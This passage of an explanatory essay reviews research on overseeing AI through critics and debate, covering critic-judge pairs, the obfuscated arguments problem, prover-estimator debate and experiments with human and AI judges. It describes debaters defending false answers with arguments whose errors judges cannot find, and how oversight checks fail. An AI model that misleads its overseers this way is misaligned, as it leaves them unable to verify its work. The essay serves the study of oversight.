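| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking mattered more. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

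A human reviewer could apply the same two conditions before relying on an AI critic. An organization can test whether the critic finds planted errors that the reviewer misses, and whether the reviewer confirms the critic's objections or just repeats them. Both tests need cases with known answers. Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles for that reason, and they only hypothesize that critics would help in the same way with fuzzier work.

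### When nobody can find the flaw

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides who is right. The debaters are meant to narrow a large disagreement to a small one that the judge can settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second questions a step that uses a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation is for a different version. A person can look up which version is installed without understanding the rest of the program.

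Debate works only if the debater on the right side can find the flaw in the other side's argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tried debates with people in all the roles and found that a debater could often defend a wrong answer with an argument whose error nobody could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. One debater correctly says that it can be divided into smaller factors, and proves this with a test that doesn't reveal them. The other says it has none, and splits this claim into two parts: there are none below some number X, and none above it. At least one part must be false, but the honest debater can't always say which. If they could, they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and finding one takes far too much computation.

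If the debaters keep splitting the range until there are a million pieces, nearly all of the claims about individual pieces will be true, because very few pieces can contain a factor. A judge who checks a few of them will probably find nothing wrong. The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and the other debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the judge might learn that the honest proof is much simpler to check. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. A debater could start with a wrong answer and choose many supporting claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is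 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The debater has almost certainly relied on at least one false claim, but doesn't know which.

The debaters in these experiments defended wrong answers on purpose, but reviewers may face the same problem when an AI system makes one honest mistake in a plan with hundreds of steps.

A judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because correct ones can also be long. Some of the honest physics arguments already had about 30 parts when the researchers had written out less than half of each. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. With 100 steps, that drops to 37%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many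 important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover first breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach a question a person can answer.

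The estimator wins if the prover can't identify a wrong probability. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give each half of the false claim a probability of 50%. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, and so can't show that 50% is too low for either half. The argument needs both halves to be true, so it fails even though nobody has found the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average win against a false argument, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with what they call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The 30-step argument isn't stable, because lowering the judge's confidence in each step from 99% to 95% lowers confidence in the conclusion from 74% to 21%.

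The method therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. To get a large change to a program approved, the prover would need enough overlapping tests that the argument still holds if a few turn out to be weak. This resembles Christiano's rule of sending back anything that isn't obviously right, and it has the same drawback, because a sound plan with no stable argument behind it won't pass.

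An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors. The proof also assumes that people answer the small questions at the end correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds for fuzzy research questions. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate and co-wrote both papers, presumably knows the method's weaknesses as well as anyone.

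### Human judges who read AI debates

In experiments before 2025, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see, but much less consistently when judges and debaters had the same information. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the quotations.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects they judged. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with AI, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false general belief about the topic. When the exchange was a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three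 short turns.

| What happened between the two choices | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser argued for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AI debaters argued for opposite statements | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of several people | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three improvements after debate were statistically significant, but more than four in ten people who read a debate on their own still chose the false statement. That group's accuracy had also started well below 50%, and people who are only guessing would move back towards 50% if they guessed again, so debate may not explain the whole improvement.

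The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it might in practice. The researchers had the adviser defend the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, while every debate had someone defending the true one. A real AI adviser would probably be right more often than the adviser in the study, and in a real debate about an unfamiliar plan, both debaters might be wrong.

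Several judges seem to do better than one, provided that they vote separately. In another part of the experiment, small groups discussed the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis, but only 28% of the judgments were that confident.

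Debate helped AI judges less consistently. Without planted beliefs, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. An organization that replaces its human judges with small models to save time could therefore make worse decisions.

These figures don't show whether the judges found the real flaws. Recchia and colleagues point out that if debate works less well on harder questions, it may be because judges become more confused or because debaters start to win with bad arguments. Researchers could tell these causes apart if experts had marked the actual errors beforehand.

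The judges in Carro's experiment lacked knowledge that other people had, and the researchers could score the debates because they knew which statements were true. Nobody could do that for a debate about a plan that no expert understands. As a closer substitute, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved only after a model's training data ended. The AI system would have to work out the answers, but the researchers would already know them and could count how many of its mistakes got past human judges with different kinds of help.
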